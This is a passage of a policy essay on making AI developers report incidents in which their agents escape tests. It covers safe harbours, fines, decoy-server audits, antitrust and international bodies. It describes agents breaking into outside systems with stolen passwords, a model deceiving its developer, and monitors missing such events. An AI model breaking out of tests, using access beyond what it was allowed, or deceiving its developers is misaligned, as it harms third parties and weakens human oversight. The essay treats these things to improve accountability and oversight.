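Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI. Thousands of pilots might have misread a clearance on a given day, but only a handful of companies run large numbers of advanced agents in security tests, so removing a company's name from a report would do little to hide its identity. NASA's main protection, anonymity, would therefore be weak in AI, and a reporting system would have to rely more on legal protection.

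Boitano's comparison with flight recorders also mixes up two institutions. Accident investigators use the recorders, while NASA relies mainly on people's own accounts. SAFE calls for both the candour of a confidential account and the detailed logs of an accident investigation, and a company will be much more reluctant to hand over the logs than to give a confidential account.

An AI channel could more easily copy NASA's practice of taking reports from individuals. An engineer who disagreed with a decision to let a test continue could write to an outside recipient without asking the company to approve the text. The study cited by Sidhu and colleagues found that people often notice what monitors miss. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large developers who report serious dangers, but an engineer who also sent logs would need protection for disclosing the employer's secrets.

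A public body could receive such reports if it had no power to punish. ExecutiveGov reports that Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September to create a five-member, non-regulatory board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI.

### Will companies report without protection?

When SAFE was proposed, it had no formal safe harbour, meaning a legal promise that companies won't suffer certain penalties for what they disclose. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned newsletter article, predicts that companies will hold back information as a result. SAFE's draft leaves regulators and affected parties with all their legal rights, so a lawyer suing a member could demand the records the member preserved for the exchange.

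This is a reasonable worry, though American companies usually have to preserve relevant records anyway once they expect a lawsuit. The greater risk to them comes from documents they would write only because someone asked for them. For example, a frank analysis of why the staff ignored an alert could be the most damaging document in the case.

Nvidia's staff are more optimistic. The alliance is betting that the security industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence will be enough, according to Axios. Julien Soriano, one of Nvidia's security chiefs, says there has been "very little pushback". Weatherford is more guarded, accepting that market pressure will always lead somebody to ask whether sharing is best for their own company.

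Companies do share information, but mostly about people who attack them. A bank that circulates a criminal's server address admits little about itself. In a SAFE report, Northgate would be admitting that its own agent broke into another company with a stolen password, which might be a crime. The lack of pushback is also weak evidence because it comes from organisations willing to talk to the alliance, while the developers with the most to admit have stayed out.

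American law has also supported this habit since the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share signs of an attack or ways to stop one. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that in November, 35 business associations asked Congress to extend the law, writing that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty" it provides. The associations have an interest in keeping that protection, and American banks had a body for sharing threat information as early as 1999, so some sharing happens without it.

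The Act would probably cover Northgate's description of the faulty proxy, since other companies could use it to defend themselves. It would be less likely to cover an explanation of why nobody scanned the logs overnight. The Act's future was uncertain in the autumn, because Congress had extended it only to 11 December 2026. The House had passed a version that would last through 2035 and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. In the Senate, the committee chairman Rand Paul would accept a long renewal only if it included a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

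Companies' behavior so far gives some support to the pessimists. OpenAI and other developers disclosed escapes that no law required them to publish. But CNA reports that the disclosures often came weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the event.

Longpre and Appel (2025) say in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many outside researchers, too, don't report the flaws they find in AI systems, or tell only one of the affected developers, because they lack legal protection and a way to distribute their findings. The paper proposes legal wording that developers could adopt to protect researchers acting in good faith, and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected.

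Even without new protection, companies will probably share warnings about flawed software. They are much less likely to report embarrassing events voluntarily, unless they expect someone else to find out.

### Fines, protection and the chance of discovery

A simple calculation shows how fines, protection and discovery work together. Suppose that Northgate's escape will cost it $20 million in claims and lost business if it becomes known, whoever reveals it. If Northgate hides the event and somebody discovers it, the company also pays a fine. A company that cares only about money will report if

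cost of reporting < chance of discovery × (cost of exposure + fine)

The table shows how likely discovery must be before reporting costs less than a cover-up. The last column assumes that confidentiality and legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $2 million, while exposure after a cover-up still costs $20 million.

| Maximum fine | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
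| $1 million | 95% | 9.5% |
| $300 million | 6% | 0.6% |

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of its own law and up to $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million.

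California's fine alone therefore gives companies little reason to report unless concealment is almost certain to be discovered. Many companies would report at lower odds of discovery than the table gives, because managers don't calculate this way and customers may forgive an honest report more readily than a cover-up. Assuming that protection cuts the cost of reporting by nine-tenths is also optimistic, but protection still makes a large difference where fines are small.

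But if the protection for reporting cancelled all liability, a developer could run reckless tests, report the damage, and leave Harrow Freight to pay for it.

American law on critical infrastructure offers a better model. A 2022 act requires companies in 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. Courts can't admit the report as evidence, but anyone can still prove the underlying facts by other means. An AI law could protect Northgate's message in the same way if the message was truthful and arrived on time, and Harrow Freight could still sue over the break-in.

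The 2022 act should also raise the chance of discovery. According to The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), companies will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident once they reasonably believe it has happened. The final rule was under government review in October and will probably take effect in early 2027. Transport is one of the 16 sectors covered, so Harrow Freight might have to report the login unless it counted as a small business. If CISA received that report and no developer had reported an escape, officials would have a reason to ask developers about it.

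### Other ways to compel a report

A government can also control access to the market. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which would cost most developers far more than a fine. This power is less effective during internal tests, because the model is not yet on the market. But the developer presumably hopes to sell the model later, and a regulator could then take into account any escapes the developer had hidden.

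A government could enforce the standard without a new law by making reporting a condition of its contracts. American defence contractors that hold sensitive information must already report cyber incidents on their systems within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days. A similar clause could require AI suppliers to report break-ins by their agents, including any that happen during tests unrelated to the contract.

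The government often buys AI through a reseller or cloud company while another company holds the records. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted contracts to provide for audit rights, incident notices and commitments to keep evidence. These clauses would have to bind everyone in the supply chain.

Private contracts can do the same for customers, but not for outsiders such as Harrow Freight, which had no contract with Northgate and had probably never heard of it. The companies that rent computing power to Northgate have contracts with it and could make reporting a condition of service, but they would be reluctant to press a customer that spends billions with them.

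Insurers usually require prompt notice of anything that might lead to a claim, and can refuse to pay if the notice is late. Wei and Heim write that incident reports can be used to estimate risks for insurance policies, so insurers also have a reason to want a common format. But a notice to an insurer is private, and a very rich developer can choose to cover its own losses.

Auditors can examine decisions as well as records. An auditor could pick 50 alerts at random from those Northgate's staff had dismissed and assess whether any should have led to a report. This would have been a useful check on decisions like the one OpenAI's staff made on 27 June, and it works regardless of which detector raised the alerts. The auditor needs access to the original records and some independence from the company paying for the audit.

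Signatories to the White House accord of September 2026 promised internal risk controls and external auditors, but the accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (ASPI, *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports*, 2026). It can't compel a company to hire an auditor or send anyone a report. However, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about what they do, so it might have a case if a signatory advertised an independent audit that never took place.

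### Testing with planted events

An authority can check whether a developer reports honestly by staging an event and seeing what report it receives. The easiest version is a drill, in which an official phones Northgate's duty officer at three in the morning, describes an imaginary break-in and asks for the report. This tests the form, the contact details and the staff, but not whether Northgate would have noticed a real break-in.

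A live test with a stand-in server, described earlier, tests the whole reporting chain. The authority swears one employee at each developer to secrecy, and that employee adds a task to the night's queue that leads the agent to log in to the server. Everyone else treats the event as real.

The decoy server keeps its own record, which serves as the answer sheet:

| | Decoy's record | Northgate's report | Eastmoor's report |
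|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 03:10 | 03:10 | 03:10 |
| Data copied | 40 customer records | Yes | Not known |
| Report arrives | | 06:40 | 10:25 |
| Time since login | | 3 hours 30 minutes | 7 hours 15 minutes |

The authority can measure the full latency because it knows when the event happened, and it can also check whether the report's content is true. Neither check requires anyone to inspect either company's detector. Eastmoor's answer of "not known" is honest, though it shows that Eastmoor's log records little.

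Companies may prepare for tests they can recognise, as Volkswagen did. If the authority always used the same cloud provider and ran its tests on Mondays, Northgate could watch that provider's addresses more closely. The authority should give no warning and vary the tests. It could borrow spare servers from real companies, run some tests at weekends, and have the agent publish a package or post on a message board instead of logging in. But varied tests are harder to compare, since one developer may get an easier set. Drawing every developer's tests at random from the same pool would make the comparison fairer over time.

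An authority could also test reporting without an accomplice. Northgate's agent got in with a password from a public code repository, and the authority could publish similar passwords for its own decoys. When an agent used one, officials could check whether its developer reported the login. Human criminals would use the passwords too, so most logins would not test a developer's reporting. The authority would also need another way to trace an agent's connection to its developer.

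Even a few tests would probably expose a developer that reports poorly. A developer that reports 70% of events on time has an 83% chance of failing at least one of five independent tests, compared with 23% for one that reports 95% on time. Since good developers will sometimes fail too, a single failure would justify more tests but not an immediate fine.

Planted events measure competence better than honesty. Northgate's managers might readily report a login to an obscure server but hide an agent's entry into a hospital's systems. A test measures honesty only if the company believes the event is real and would rather not report it, so some decoys should look important. That will make the tests more disruptive, because an engineer who thinks her company has broken into a hospital's systems may shut down every agent it runs. The authority would need a way to reveal the test quickly once the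 report arrived or the deadline passed.

### Sharing between rivals

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. American and European law both prohibit agreements that restrain competition, and exchanging sensitive commercial information can help companies reach such agreements. A full incident report might reveal what an unreleased model can do, how many agents a developer runs and who its customers are. Developers that used these reports to agree to delay their next models could be breaking the law, even if they did it for safety.

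The 2015 sharing act lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating American antitrust law, but it doesn't let them fix prices or divide up customers. The exemption doesn't cover some AI safety events, such as a model deceiving its developer without touching another company's systems.

An independent recipient can avoid most of the problem. Northgate would send its full report to an authority or to an exchange like SAFE, which would tell other developers about the faulty proxy and leave out the rest.

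SAFE's recommendations could raise a different competition problem, because several alliance members sell security products or, like Palo Alto Networks, have contributed their own tools to the alliance. Independent governance would have to prevent SAFE's analysts from recommending a member's product by name, which would favour that company and prescribe an implementation. If they instead recommended "a tool that can block an agent's outgoing connections", any supplier could compete to provide it.

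### Where national law stops

Australia's government wants AI companies to report rogue-agent incidents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. It hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026, according to ASPI. Unlike the rules compared earlier, such a law would require companies to warn the affected organisation.

Australia could enforce the standard against OpenAI, which does business there. It would be much harder to enforce against a developer with no customers, staff or bank account in Australia, even if that developer's agent entered an Australian server. Australia would have to ask the developer's government for help, and that government might not want to share the details of an unfixed flaw.

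Some governments are making their own agreements with developers. The Straits Times reports that in October Anthropic signed one with Singapore that covers, among other subjects, technical exchanges on incident response. Such an agreement can quickly set up a channel for messages, but if 50 countries each negotiated one with every developer, there would soon be no common format.

Canada has discussed an international "technology stability board" with the other G7 countries, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would mainly evaluate models before release, and nobody had launched it by late September. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had suggested a body like the Financial Stability Board, which can't legally bind its members. An AI equivalent could agree on a common report, as the Financial Stability Board did for banks,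 but national authorities would still have to impose any fines.

In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a public register of significant safety incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, consider the companies' voluntary commitments insufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, didn't sign, because he thinks the recent incidents point mainly to engineering errors rather than a threat to human existence. His view doesn't weaken the case for a register, since the aviation reports that NASA collects are also mostly about ordinary errors.
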